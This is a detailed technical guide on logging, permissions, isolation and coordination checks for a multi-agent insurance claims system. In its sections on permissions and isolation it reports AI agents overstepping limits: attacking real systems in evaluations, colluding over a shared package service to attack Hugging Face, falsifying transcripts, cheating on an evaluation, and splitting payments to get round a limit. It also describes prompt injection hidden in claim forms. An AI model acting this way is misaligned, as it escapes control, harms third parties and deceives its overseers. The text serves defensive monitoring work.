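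A snapshot can reliably show whether policy lookup and the fraud check have both finished, because once they have, that stays true. It can also show how many times an agent had been suspended by time *t*. It may not show what triage was doing while the fraud check was suspended, unless it happens to capture that moment. Biswas cautions that a snapshot usually reflects a state that "might have occurred", since concurrent events have no single true order. The paper reports no trial of the method. It also assumes that every agent keeps the required log, but the insurer has only the request and the response for the fraud check.

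### Three tests of the log

An orderly log can still be missing important entries, so the insurer should compare it with records that the agents don't write. The agents make 500,000 model calls a month, 25 for each of 20,000 claims. If the gateway counted 500,000 calls and the log held 497,000, then 3,000 calls would have left no span. The insurer should also match individual response identifiers, because duplicate entries can hide missing ones in the totals.

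Supplier B's bill should reveal calls that bypassed the gateway if they used the insurer's account. Supplier C's bill counts the fraud scores, and the bank statement lists the payments. The comparison can't find every gap, because some actions leave no outside record. If triage read a file it didn't need and the file server kept no access log, nothing would show that the entry was missing.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the log since the software wrote it. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each record *rᵢ* gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

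*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

The symbol ‖ means the two items are joined. Changing record 100 changes its hash and every hash after it.

However, a person with full control of the log could change record 100 and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the most recent records. If the insurer sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, tampering with anything logged before the last hash sent can be detected. Even so, a hash chain can't prove that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that every action produced a record. If the software logs "cover confirmed" for a lookup that never took place, the chain can only show whether that false entry was changed later.

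Finally, deployers can test whether the log is enough to reconstruct a run. Each month, somebody who didn't build the system could take ten past payments and write down, from the log alone, which agent did what, in what order, on what information and with what authority. A colleague could then compare this account with the claim file and the bank's records. The ten should include a few known failures, since routine payments are easy to reconstruct.

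Sentry's worked case shows why a log of events without their content would probably fail this test. Its author built a system in which one agent argued for a technical proposal, a second argued against it, and a third weighed the two briefs. The third agent's analyses leaned towards one side. The cause was a web search by the second agent, which had returned a single generic result while the first agent's searches found three or four solid data points each. Every span reported success. The author found the fault only by reading the tool outputs at each step. (Sentry sells monitoring software, but the example doesn't depend on its product.)

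The burst-pipe claim from the first section is a similar case. Metadata would show two successful agents and a payment. To find the error, an investigator would need the customer's message, the claim record and the text the policy-lookup agent received.

The log must contain the agents' original outputs, because the agents may behave differently if the deployer runs the same claim through them again. OpenTelemetry has a field for the random seed of a model call, but it describes repeated seeds as only "more likely" to return the same result. Even a log with the original outputs may lack some of the model's reasoning, because some providers withhold it.

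### What full logs cost and what sampling loses

Each model call resends much of the conversation so far, so a record of its full text might take 200 KB. At 500,000 calls a month, the insurer would add about 100 GB of logs each month. Plain cloud storage costs roughly two or three US cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping a year of logs would cost around $30 a month. Services that index the text for searching charge much more. The storage itself is cheap for this insurer, although Rao and colleagues report that several workshop participants named cost as an obstacle to monitoring, particularly for long agent tasks.

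Many firms nevertheless keep only a random sample of traces. In the earlier example, an error affects one claim in 5,000, or about four a month. If the insurer keeps a 5% sample, there is about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that it keeps none of the four traces. If a customer complains about a particular claim, there is a 95% chance that the insurer no longer has its trace.

Far fewer complete traces are kept if each agent's software samples independently. The chance of keeping all five parts of a claim would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. At 20,000 claims a month, that is one complete trace every 13 years on average. The flag in the `traceparent` header exists partly to prevent this, by letting later agents follow the first agent's sampling decision.

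However, a sampling decision made at the start of a run can't favour runs that go wrong later. OpenTelemetry lists five facts that software should supply at the start of a span to help with sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these predicts whether a claim will be wrongly paid. Tail sampling instead holds each trace until the run ends, then applies rules to decide whether to keep it. Since a claim may take up to 72 hours, the insurer would need to hold about 10 GB at a time.

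The rules could keep every run with an error, a broken property, a message outside the permitted map, a handover to a person or an unusual number of model calls. They could also keep the first 200 claims after any component changes. If these rules flagged 4% of claims and the flagged runs were ordinary in size, the options would compare as follows.

| What the insurer keeps | Volume per month | Chance of keeping a flagged failure | Chance of keeping an unflagged failure |
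|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 5 GB | 5% | 5% |
| Every flagged run | 4 GB | 100% | 0% |
| Every flagged run and a random 5% of the rest | 8.8 GB | 100% | 5% |
| Everything | 100 GB | 100% | 100% |

The third option is better than pure random sampling and costs little more. The random part is essential because flagged runs are untypical and would give a misleading error rate for property 5. But the burst-pipe claim would probably not trigger any of the rules, and the insurer might learn of such an error only from a complaint or an audit. With volumes this small, the insurer should keep all logs for as long as complaints usually take to arrive and only then start deleting some, subject to any legal retention period.

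### Personal data in the log

Privacy is the stronger reason to limit full logs. Claims contain bank details, home addresses and sometimes medical letters. Because each model call can resend earlier documents, one letter could appear in the log two dozen times. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the project's tools leave out prompts and tool arguments by default because these can contain sensitive data. An insurer that accepts the default will protect its customers better, but its logs will fail the sufficiency test.

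Removing names from logs doesn't guarantee that users stay anonymous. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user, even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. For example, a record of a fence claim from a particular street on the night of a storm might identify the customer as easily as a name would.

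Some checks do not need the original data. For property 4, the monitor only has to detect whether the bank account changed, so the log can store a keyed hash of the account number, which is a fingerprint computed with a secret key. If two hashes match, the account is the same. If the hash did not use a key, anyone could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

The insurer can also store the text separately from the spans and put only a fingerprint of each document in the hash chain. It can then delete a customer's letter without breaking the chain. Each fingerprint should include a random value, which the insurer deletes along with the letter so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents.

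Redaction may remove the evidence an investigator needs. For example, if hidden instructions in a claim form misled the intake agent, a filter that deleted free text would delete those instructions too. The insurer should therefore keep the original text for a limited time, encrypt it, restrict access to a few named investigators and log each time one of them reads it.

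## Checking permissions, delegation and isolation

The log of the fence claim records that the payment agent was authorized to pay up to $2,000. To know whether the agent could have paid $20,000, the insurer has to find out what, if anything, would have blocked the payment.

### Five places to enforce a boundary

A boundary holds only if something outside the agent refuses the forbidden action. The insurer can place that refusal at five points.

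| Point | Example of a refusal | Record it leaves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The database rejects a write from the policy-lookup agent | The database's access log | A permitted write with wrong content |
| Tool gateway | The gateway rejects a payment above the limit | Each request, its details and the decision | Calls that go round the gateway |
| Network | The firewall blocks an unapproved address | Source, destination and volume | What an approved service passes on |
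| Message channel | The channel drops a message from policy lookup to intake | Sender, receiver and decision | The meaning of permitted messages |
| Shared storage | The file server denies access to another customer's folder | The file access log | What a reader does with a file |

A tool gateway is a server that receives every tool call, compares it with the deployer's rules and forwards or refuses it. It works only if the agents have no other route to the tool. With a banking tool, for example, the gateway should hold the bank credential itself, and the bank's access log should list no requests from any other address.

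The insurer can apply all five points to the two agents it built. For intake and triage, it depends on the controls that supplier A's platform offers, and for the fraud check, it can control only the exchange with supplier C.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a boundary

The insurer might instead write "never change the customer's bank account" in the triage agent's prompt. The instruction makes a change less likely, but if the model requests one anyway, the software will carry it out.

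Prompts can have a large effect. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes hacking tests in which the company's models sometimes attacked systems outside their task. These attacks could become more than 100 times rarer when the models ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The result is preliminary and doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. But a fault that affects 1% of the insurer's claims would still occur twice a month if it became 100 times rarer. By contrast, if the agent's credential doesn't permit the change, the database refuses every attempt.

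A prompt can also be wrong about the boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude, the company's language model, had to break into the systems of fictional companies. Each run involved a single model without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

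Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it used, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the supposedly sealed network was open to the internet. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped, and that both firms could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the incidents.

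The false statement in the prompt contributed to the harm, because the models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. When signs appeared that the systems were real, one model continued its attack, another concluded again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, supplier A can replace the model under the insurer's agents, so the insurer shouldn't rely on one model's reaction to maintain a boundary.

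### Narrowing authority at each handoff

Only the payment agent can send money, but it should do so only when triage or a claims handler has ordered the payment. For the fence claim, delegation could work as follows.

1. The head of claims payments allows triage to order payments of up to $2,000 on routine claims.
2. Triage classes the fence claim as routine. The software around triage issues a token, which is a signed permit that other programs can check. It covers this claim, version 1 of the record and a payment of up to $1,400, and it expires after 15 minutes.
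3. The payment agent asks the gateway for the transfer and attaches the token.
4. The gateway checks the signature, claim, version, amount and expiry, and looks up whether anyone has since withdrawn the authority.

If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the head of claims payments allows, *A*₁ the set that triage passes on and *A*₂ the set that the gateway permits, then each set must lie within the one before:

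*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂

A program can check this by comparing each token in the log with the authority it came from. It should flag any token that covers a larger amount, a different claim or a longer period. The rule sets only an upper limit, so a token for $2,000 would also satisfy it but would let the payment agent overpay the fence claim by $600.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a token name the agent now acting and the agents that acted before it. Under the standard, the receiving program must ignore the earlier names when it decides on access. Those names help an investigator, but the program that issues each token still has to narrow the authority that token grants.

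Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They also note that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents mid-task. If the fraud manager freezes the fence claim at 10:41:50, the payment agent will still request the transfer at 10:42:07. A gateway that checked only the signature and expiry would allow the transfer, because the token remains valid until about 10:56. The lookup in step 4 prevents this if the list of withdrawn authority is current.

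The insurer can test revocation by withdrawing authority over a dummy claim halfway through processing. It should then search the log for any privileged action on that claim after the withdrawal. The test should include a claim waiting in a queue, since stopping the agent doesn't necessarily cancel jobs it has already submitted.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that could write to a protected directory. A user who had no access to the billing file in that directory named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

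At the insurer, the policy-lookup agent is allowed to tell the payment agent whether a claim is covered, but not to order a payment. Hidden text in a claim form might still lead it to write "Covered. Approved for immediate payment of $1,900." Checking the message against the map of permitted interactions wouldn't flag it, because the policy-lookup agent is allowed to message the payment agent. If the payment agent treats the message as an order, the bank receives a valid request from an agent authorized to make it. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible to this mistake, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question a user's authority.

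A gateway that requires a token should refuse this payment. The following query searches the bank's records for any payment that went through without one. The gateway has entered each token's number in those records as the payment reference.

```sql
SELECT p.claim, p.amount
FROM bank_payments p
LEFT JOIN tokens t
  ON t.id = p.reference
 AND t.claim = p.claim
 AND t.issuer IN ('triage', 'claims_handler')
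 AND t.max_amount >= p.amount
 AND p.time BETWEEN t.issued AND t.expires
WHERE t.id IS NULL;
```

The query finds nothing if the hidden text misled triage, because triage would then issue a genuine token. Catching that error requires checking the decision itself, as the audit for property 5 does. An agent might also launch a second agent that has rights the first lacks. The insurer can prevent this by never giving a new agent more authority than the agent that launched it.

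### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

None of the insurer's agents can start another, but an update to supplier A's platform might let triage launch helpers to read long medical reports. If triage crashed or somebody stopped it, the helpers could keep running with valid credentials. This query lists anything they did more than a minute after their parent ended:

```sql
SELECT a.agent_id, a.action, a.time
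FROM actions a
JOIN agents child  ON child.id = a.agent_id
JOIN agents parent ON parent.id = child.parent_id
WHERE a.time > parent.ended + INTERVAL '60 seconds';
```

The query needs an end time for every parent. A crashed agent may not record one, so the platform should enter it when the agent's regular status signals stop. The query would also miss a helper's own helper whose immediate parent is still running, so the insurer has to compare each agent with all its ancestors. Idle helpers leave no actions in the log and appear only in the platform's list of running agents.

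To prevent orphaned agents, Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should also stop its sub-agents, that every agent should have a maximum lifespan, and that the platform should cap how many agents run at once.

### Three permitted payments that break the limit

Suppose the insurer raises the payment agent's limit to $5,000 and then receives a claim for $12,000. The agent requests the full amount, the gateway refuses, and the agent pays the claim in three parts of $4,000. The agent could do this without any harmful aim, since its task was to settle the claim and the gateway's error message included the limit.

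The gateway applied the rule *aᵢ* ≤ *L* to each payment *aᵢ*, where *L* is $5,000, and all three payments satisfy it. But the insurer wanted to limit the total that a claim can receive without a person's approval:

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ* ≤ *L*

To enforce this, the gateway has to remember the total already paid on the claim, *Sₙ₋₁*, and allow the next payment only if:

*Sₙ₋₁* + *aₙ* ≤ *L*

The total starts at zero, and the gateway refuses any payment that would take it above *L*, so the total can never exceed the limit. In the example, the gateway allows the first $4,000 payment and refuses the second because it would bring the total to $8,000. The temporal logic used for properties 1 and 2 can't express this rule because it can't add amounts.

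The first $4,000 has still left the account. The gateway can prevent that by comparing the full value of the claim with the limit before it makes any payment. It should also keep the running total, in case an agent enters the loss in stages.

Simultaneous requests can defeat the rule. If three copies of the payment agent each request $4,000 at the same moment, the gateway might read a total of zero three times and approve all three. It must therefore check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step. With *R* for the money reserved but not yet paid, the condition becomes:

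*Sₙ₋₁* + *R* + *aₙ* ≤ *L*

The gateway releases the reservation if the bank rejects the payment. If the agent retries after a timeout, it should reuse the same payment number so that the gateway counts the payment once.

A limit on total payments per claim won't catch a loss that an agent or customer splits into three claims. A limit on total payments to each bank account over 30 days would, but it would also block a roofer whom the insurer pays directly for work on many houses. The insurer could set higher limits for approved tradespeople and send other cases to a person.

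### One customer's data in another's claim

Credentials and limits control actions, but a permitted message can still carry information across a boundary. If one copy of the triage agent handles two neighbours' storm claims in the same context, its note on one claim might mention the other neighbour's medical condition. Reid and colleagues trace this to training on conversations with a single user, which leaves a model unable to reliably track which information belongs to whom.

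They cite Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. The insurer can't use this figure to predict its own leakage rate, because the study dates from 2023–24 and tested models that are now old, and because summarising a meeting differs from handling a claim. The first section's finding about longer exchanges, from more recent work by Yang and colleagues (2026), is consistent with the earlier result.

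The safer design keeps other customers' data out of the context. Each claim gets a fresh context, and each agent receives only the fields it needs. Agents can also work with placeholders, such as "account 17", which a trusted program replaces with the real value only after checking that the recipient may see it. Filters on outgoing text are a useful last check, but they can miss a disclosure that is worded unexpectedly.

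To verify the separation, the insurer should label every document with its customer and search the traces for any model input that contains a document from someone else's claim. This finds exposure even when the agent's reply contains none of the other customer's information. The insurer can also place a unique invented phrase in a dummy customer's file, then search for it in other customers' letters and traces and in the agents' stored notes. Dummy files are a weak test for rare faults, though. If contexts mixed in one claim out of 500, the insurer would need about 1,500 dummy claims for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

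### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known failure of isolation between agents happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability. Each test run had its own container, an environment meant to be separate from the others, with no direct internet access. The agents could obtain software only through an internal package service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used that service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

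The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI tools for much of the analysis and say these tools were often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

OpenAI had assumed that running agents in separate containers would isolate them from each other. But the agents shared the package service, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, wasn't designed to isolate its users. OpenAI hosted the service, so it was responsible for checking this. Its records contained warnings weeks before the attack.

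| Date in 2026 | What the records showed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a test whose agents were using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable | OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a credential the agents had shared, and resumed tests on 7 July |
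| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt service | The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July |
| 19 July | Another alert revealed unusual activity | OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the tests |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's repair removed one shared credential but left the shared channel in place.

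Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says the logs its monitors received were unaffected. The falsification is another reason to check transcripts against gateway and network records.

In these developer's tests, the agents had instructions to hack, ran without the usual safeguards and mostly used an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. An insurer's agents are much less likely to behave this way. Lowenstein Sandler fairly concludes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the two companies' disclosures don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) cite another case, from September, in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind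 used an unmonitored channel to coordinate cheating on an evaluation.

Many firms outside AI laboratories have the conditions behind the failure: shared services, reused credentials and alerts that nobody escalates. Agents that can't complete a task may also look for another way to do it. In OpenAI's test, the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At the insurer, a run of refusals on one claim should therefore trigger an alert to a person before the agent finds a workaround like the three-part payment.

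### Testing isolation in the live system

The insurer should start with an inventory of every place that two agents can both write to and read from. Besides folders and databases, it should include places that nobody intended for messages, such as caches, job queues, error logs and package stores. A program can then use the agents' actual permissions to find hidden channels. If *W*(*i*) is the set of places where agent *i* can write and *R*(*j*) the set that agent *j* can read, then *i* can send information to *j* whenever the two sets overlap:

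*W*(*i*) ∩ *R*(*j*) ≠ ∅

Suppose an insurer's intake, triage, policy lookup and payment agents can all read and edit a free-text notes field on the claim record. Each agent can then use the field to pass information to the other three, which creates 12 one-way links, but the insurer's map of permitted links includes only four of them. The insurer can restrict which agents can write to the field, or add the other eight links to the map and monitor them.

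The inventory also has to cover indirect routes. If an agent can reach a service that can reach the internet, the insurer shouldn't assume the agent is offline.

Next, the insurer can test the boundaries with dummy data. A script should try to cross them, because a model might refuse. The script should use each agent's real credentials and run on the machine where that agent runs.

| Probe | What should refuse it |
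|---|---|
| Connect to an outside test address that the insurer owns | Firewall |
| Write a marked file as one agent and read it as another, for each forbidden pair | File server |
| Change the bank account on a completed dummy claim | Tool gateway |
| Send a marked message on each forbidden link | Message channel |
| Open one dummy customer's file while handling another's claim | File server |

A probe passes only if the system refuses the attempt and the refusal appears in the log. Each probe should also include a permitted action that ought to succeed. Otherwise, a broken script or a network fault would look like a working boundary.

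The insurer should repeat the probes daily and after every component change. If a boundary failed just after a daily probe, about 670 claims would pass through before the next probe. Probing can also find an open path before any agent uses it. In Anthropic's review, only about one run in 23,500 involved a breach of a real organisation, so reading a small sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed the problem. A connection test on each machine would have revealed the open network.

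Probes test only the routes that someone has thought of. OpenAI plans to add tripwires alongside its automated probes. The insurer could set a tripwire by planting a decoy credential or a fictional customer file that no legitimate task needs, and raising an alarm whenever anyone uses it. This can reveal an agent that arrived by an unknown route, but only if the agent touches the decoy.

The insurer needs supplier A's permission before it probes the rented platform, and it can't run scripts on supplier C's servers at all. It can send C dummy claims, but a fraud score wouldn't show whether C had mixed them with another insurer's data.

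## Detecting coordination failures in live traffic

Every agent in the burst-pipe claim stayed within its permissions, so no gateway rule or isolation test would have stopped the payment. The error arose because two agents interpreted the same field differently. This was a coordination failure, meaning a wrong outcome caused by interactions between agents that share a goal. (The next section covers agents that coordinate against their principal's interests.) A coordination failure can leave a trace in which every step is marked successful, so deployers need to look for other signs.

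### What the main study of failures found

The standard evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and Magentic-One, on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They read 150 traces closely to draw up a list of 14 failure types, then used an AI judge to label the full set.

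Human annotators applied the list with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* the rate expected by chance, then:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score of 0.88 is high, but the annotators reached it after discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions.

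| Category | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a completed step (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Approving faulty work (9.1%) |

The 32.3% figure probably overstates the share of failures due to interaction, because it includes cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without that type, the share falls to 19.1%. On the other hand, some verification failures are also interaction failures, because one agent wrongly approves another's work.

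These percentages are shares of failures, not of all runs. The frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of their benchmark tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite that range as a failure rate in production, but the study did not measure production failures.

Most of the traces came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later used the same categories to sort failures in its own agents' runs. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected five kinds of failure into chains of arithmetic run by Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three models recovered from every tool fault, but they never recovered after wrong material had entered the context or an agent had acted too early.

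The share of failures due to interaction also depends on the task and on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could consult a stronger model. On software repairs, the agents often ignored the advice when an outside rule triggered the consultation. They ignored it much less on a second benchmark. None of the three studies reran the original seven frameworks, so they don't directly update the old percentages. But researchers were still finding the same types of failure in 2026.

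### Misread and incomplete handoffs

An agent that delegates work can leave out information the next agent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured this in a system where an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) delegated coding to sub-agents. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a field name that the finished program needed to use but never passed it on. The true rate of lost context is probably higher, because the count covers only field names, which a program can search for, and excludes names that the orchestrator passed on after the sub-agent had written the code.

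The sign of a coordination failure is a fact that appears in the sender's input but not in the receiver's. The insurer can list the facts each handoff must carry and have a program check both inputs for them.

When one agent hands information to another, restrictions on using a fact are more likely to be lost than the fact itself. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs that contained restrictions such as "for the coordinator only". It scored their survival from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept word for word). Uncompressed summaries scored about 0.80. Limiting summaries to 25 words lowered the score to about 0.57, although nearly all the operational facts survived. At the insurer, a handler might write "do not pay until the surveyor has reported", and the payment agent might receive only "surveyor's report pending".

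A structured handoff replaces free text with named fields, and a schema defines which fields are required and what type of value each can hold. This makes handoffs easier to check, but the evidence that it prevents information loss is mixed. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examined 72 handoffs in which an agent shortened the content but kept the schema. After 27.8% of them, a restriction on what agents could do was no longer in force, though no agent took the forbidden action.

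A schema check also can't verify that a value is true. Wang and colleagues gave agents a typed list of the people allowed to see each sensitive fact. With a correct list, the agents leaked nothing in 48 trials, but with a wrong one they leaked in 44 of 48, as often as with no restriction. The burst-pipe record would likewise pass a schema check, because 3 April is a valid date in the right field, even though the pipe burst on 28 March.

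| Check | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | A missing date or a negative amount | A valid date that is wrong |
| Comparison of fields | A loss dated after the report | A report date entered as the loss date |
| Source quotation | A date found nowhere in the customer's message | A real quotation that the agent misunderstood |
| Second reading of the original documents | Most misreadings | A misreading that both readers share |

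Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, built a version of the quotation check. The orchestrator lists each of the user's requirements as an exact quotation with a condition that software can test. A program drops any item whose quotation isn't in the request, then tests the final decision against the rest. On runs without tampering, two of the models violated a requirement more often with this method than with ordinary structured handoffs (11.1% of runs against 2.8% for one model, and 16.7% against 8.3% for the other). The paper did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the remaining violations in the main experiment disappeared, so the weak point was the orchestrator's reading of the request.

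### Errors that spread downstream

An agent usually treats what another agent sends it as given. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, followed local errors through 1,828 traces from nine combinations of system and benchmark. They counted errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. In one trace, a browsing agent returned geographically inconsistent claims, and the receiving agent reasoned from them without objecting.

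Of 3,044 such errors, 17.6% were passed on unresolved. Agents often corrected or worked around their own mistakes, but another worker agent repaired only 1.4% of the errors and an orchestrator intervened in 9.8%. Most of these traces came from older models and from failed runs, so the percentages won't carry over to a claims process. Still, they give the insurer little reason to expect the payment agent to correct the intake agent's work.

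Automatic retries don't solve this either. In *OrchestraBench*, repeating a step while the bad material was still in the context reproduced the error and delayed its detection. If the insurer reruns a doubtful claim, it should start from the customer's documents, not the existing claim record.

In a trace, a spreading error looks like a fact from a single origin that several agents repeat. If policy lookup, the fraud check and payment all use the same loss date, the insurer still has only one reading of that date. The software should store a source with every important fact, such as a passage in a letter or a database query. A program can then check the sources of the date, amount and cover decision behind each payment, and flag any that trace back only to another agent's text.

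The rule has to specify the right kind of source. In the burst-pipe claim, 3 April does have a source, because it is the day the customer submitted the form. A rule that accepted a loss date only from the customer's description of the damage would have flagged the claim.

### Agreement on a shared mistake

The insurer might let three agents discuss doubtful claims until they agree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Premature consensus, or agreement before any agent had checked the evidence, occurred in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Individual reasoning errors were equally common in both.

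When most agents started with a wrong answer, the majority stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time. An agent with the right answer was more than twice as likely to be overruled as to change the group's answer. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving the agents a document search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

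The debating agents all used open-weight models, many of them small, so stronger models would probably fail less often. But Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite work from 2025 that found the same pattern, in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views.

The telltale sign of a coordination failure is an agent changing its answer without new evidence. If the triage agent switches from "doubtful" to "routine" after reading another agent's opinion, and no agent has opened a document or queried a database since its first answer, the switch adds no information about the claim. The insurer should record each agent's answer before it sees the others', flag these switches, and send the claim to a person if a minority view disappears without a check. It shouldn't rely on the agents' stated confidence, because Pitre and colleagues found that it rose even when the answers were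 wrong.

They also trained a simple statistical model to predict premature consensus one round ahead, using patterns such as disagreement and changes of answer without reading any messages. It was correct in 66% of debates, compared with 53% for a language model acting as judge and 56% for never warning. Four in ten of its warnings were false. The model could help decide which claims to review first, but it's too inaccurate to use for stopping payments.

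### How correlated errors weaken an agreement check

Agents can also share a mistake without communicating. Suppose two agents each choose one of several settlement codes for every claim, and the insurer pays automatically if the codes match. Let *N* be the number of claims, *p* the chance that the first agent is wrong, *q* the chance that the second is wrong when the first is, and *s* the chance that they choose the same wrong code when both are wrong. The number of wrong codes that pass the check is:

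*N* × *p* × *q* × *s*

When two agents each err on 10% of 20,000 claims, the number they both get wrong depends on *q*, the probability that one errs on a claim given that the other does. If their errors are independent, *q* is also 10%, and both are wrong on 200 claims. If *q* is 50%, both are wrong on 1,000.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, which provides a measured rate for *s*.

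| Result for 20,000 claims | Independent errors | One error implies the other half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents wrong | 200 | 1,000 |
| Same wrong code, so the claim passes | 120 | 600 |
| Different codes, so a person reviews the claim | 3,680 | 2,400 |

The linked errors trigger fewer alarms and leave five times as many wrong codes unreviewed. An insurer that tracked only the disagreement rate would think its agents had improved.

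The 60% comes from data, but the 10% error rate and the two values of *q* are assumptions. The 60% may also not carry over to settlement codes. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. At 42%, 84 or 420 wrong codes would pass, depending on *q*. Exam questions also differ from claims, and the averages cover many weak models and models from different companies.

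The insurer's own rate could well be higher. Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two agents built on supplier B's model are therefore a poor check on each other. If supplier A doesn't disclose which model its platform uses, the insurer can't know whether a second opinion from triage comes from the same model as the first.

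Adding more models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The insurer can estimate *q* and *s* from claims that a handler has audited. But 300 random audits would contain only about 30 errors by the first agent, so an estimate of 50% for *q* would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. The insurer would need several months of audits to get a useful estimate, and an update to either model could make the earlier audits irrelevant.

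### Gradual drift from the task

In drift, each step departs only slightly from the one before, but the agents end up doing something nobody asked for. Files that agents share or keep between claims make this more likely, because one agent can record a guess that the next agent treats as an instruction.

For example, supplier A's platform might let the triage agents share a file of working notes. After a storm, a handler accepts a single photo for one claim because the customer's street is closed, and a triage agent records that "one photo is enough for storm claims". A week later, another copy of the agent applies this to a claim for a leaking roof and shortens the note to "one photo is enough". By the end of the month, because each agent follows the file, they are releasing claims as routine that should go to a person under the insurer's rules.

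The trace contains two signals of coordination failure. One is a shared-file instruction that no person wrote or approved. The platform should record the author and source of every entry so that a program can list the instructions that come only from agents. The other is a slow change in aggregate figures, such as the share of claims classified as routine at triage.

The insurer has to compare that share with a fixed baseline. If 60% of claims are normally routine and about 4,670 arrive each week, chance alone will rarely move the weekly share by more than 2.2 percentage points. That is three standard errors:

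3 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 4,670) ≈ 0.022

If the share rose by one point a week, an alarm set at 2.2 points above the baseline would usually sound by the third week. An alarm that compared each week with the previous one would rarely sound, because each change would be only one point. A real storm can also raise the share, so a person has to investigate the alarm. Running the same 50 old claims through the agents every week would help separate the causes, because those claims don't change with the weather.

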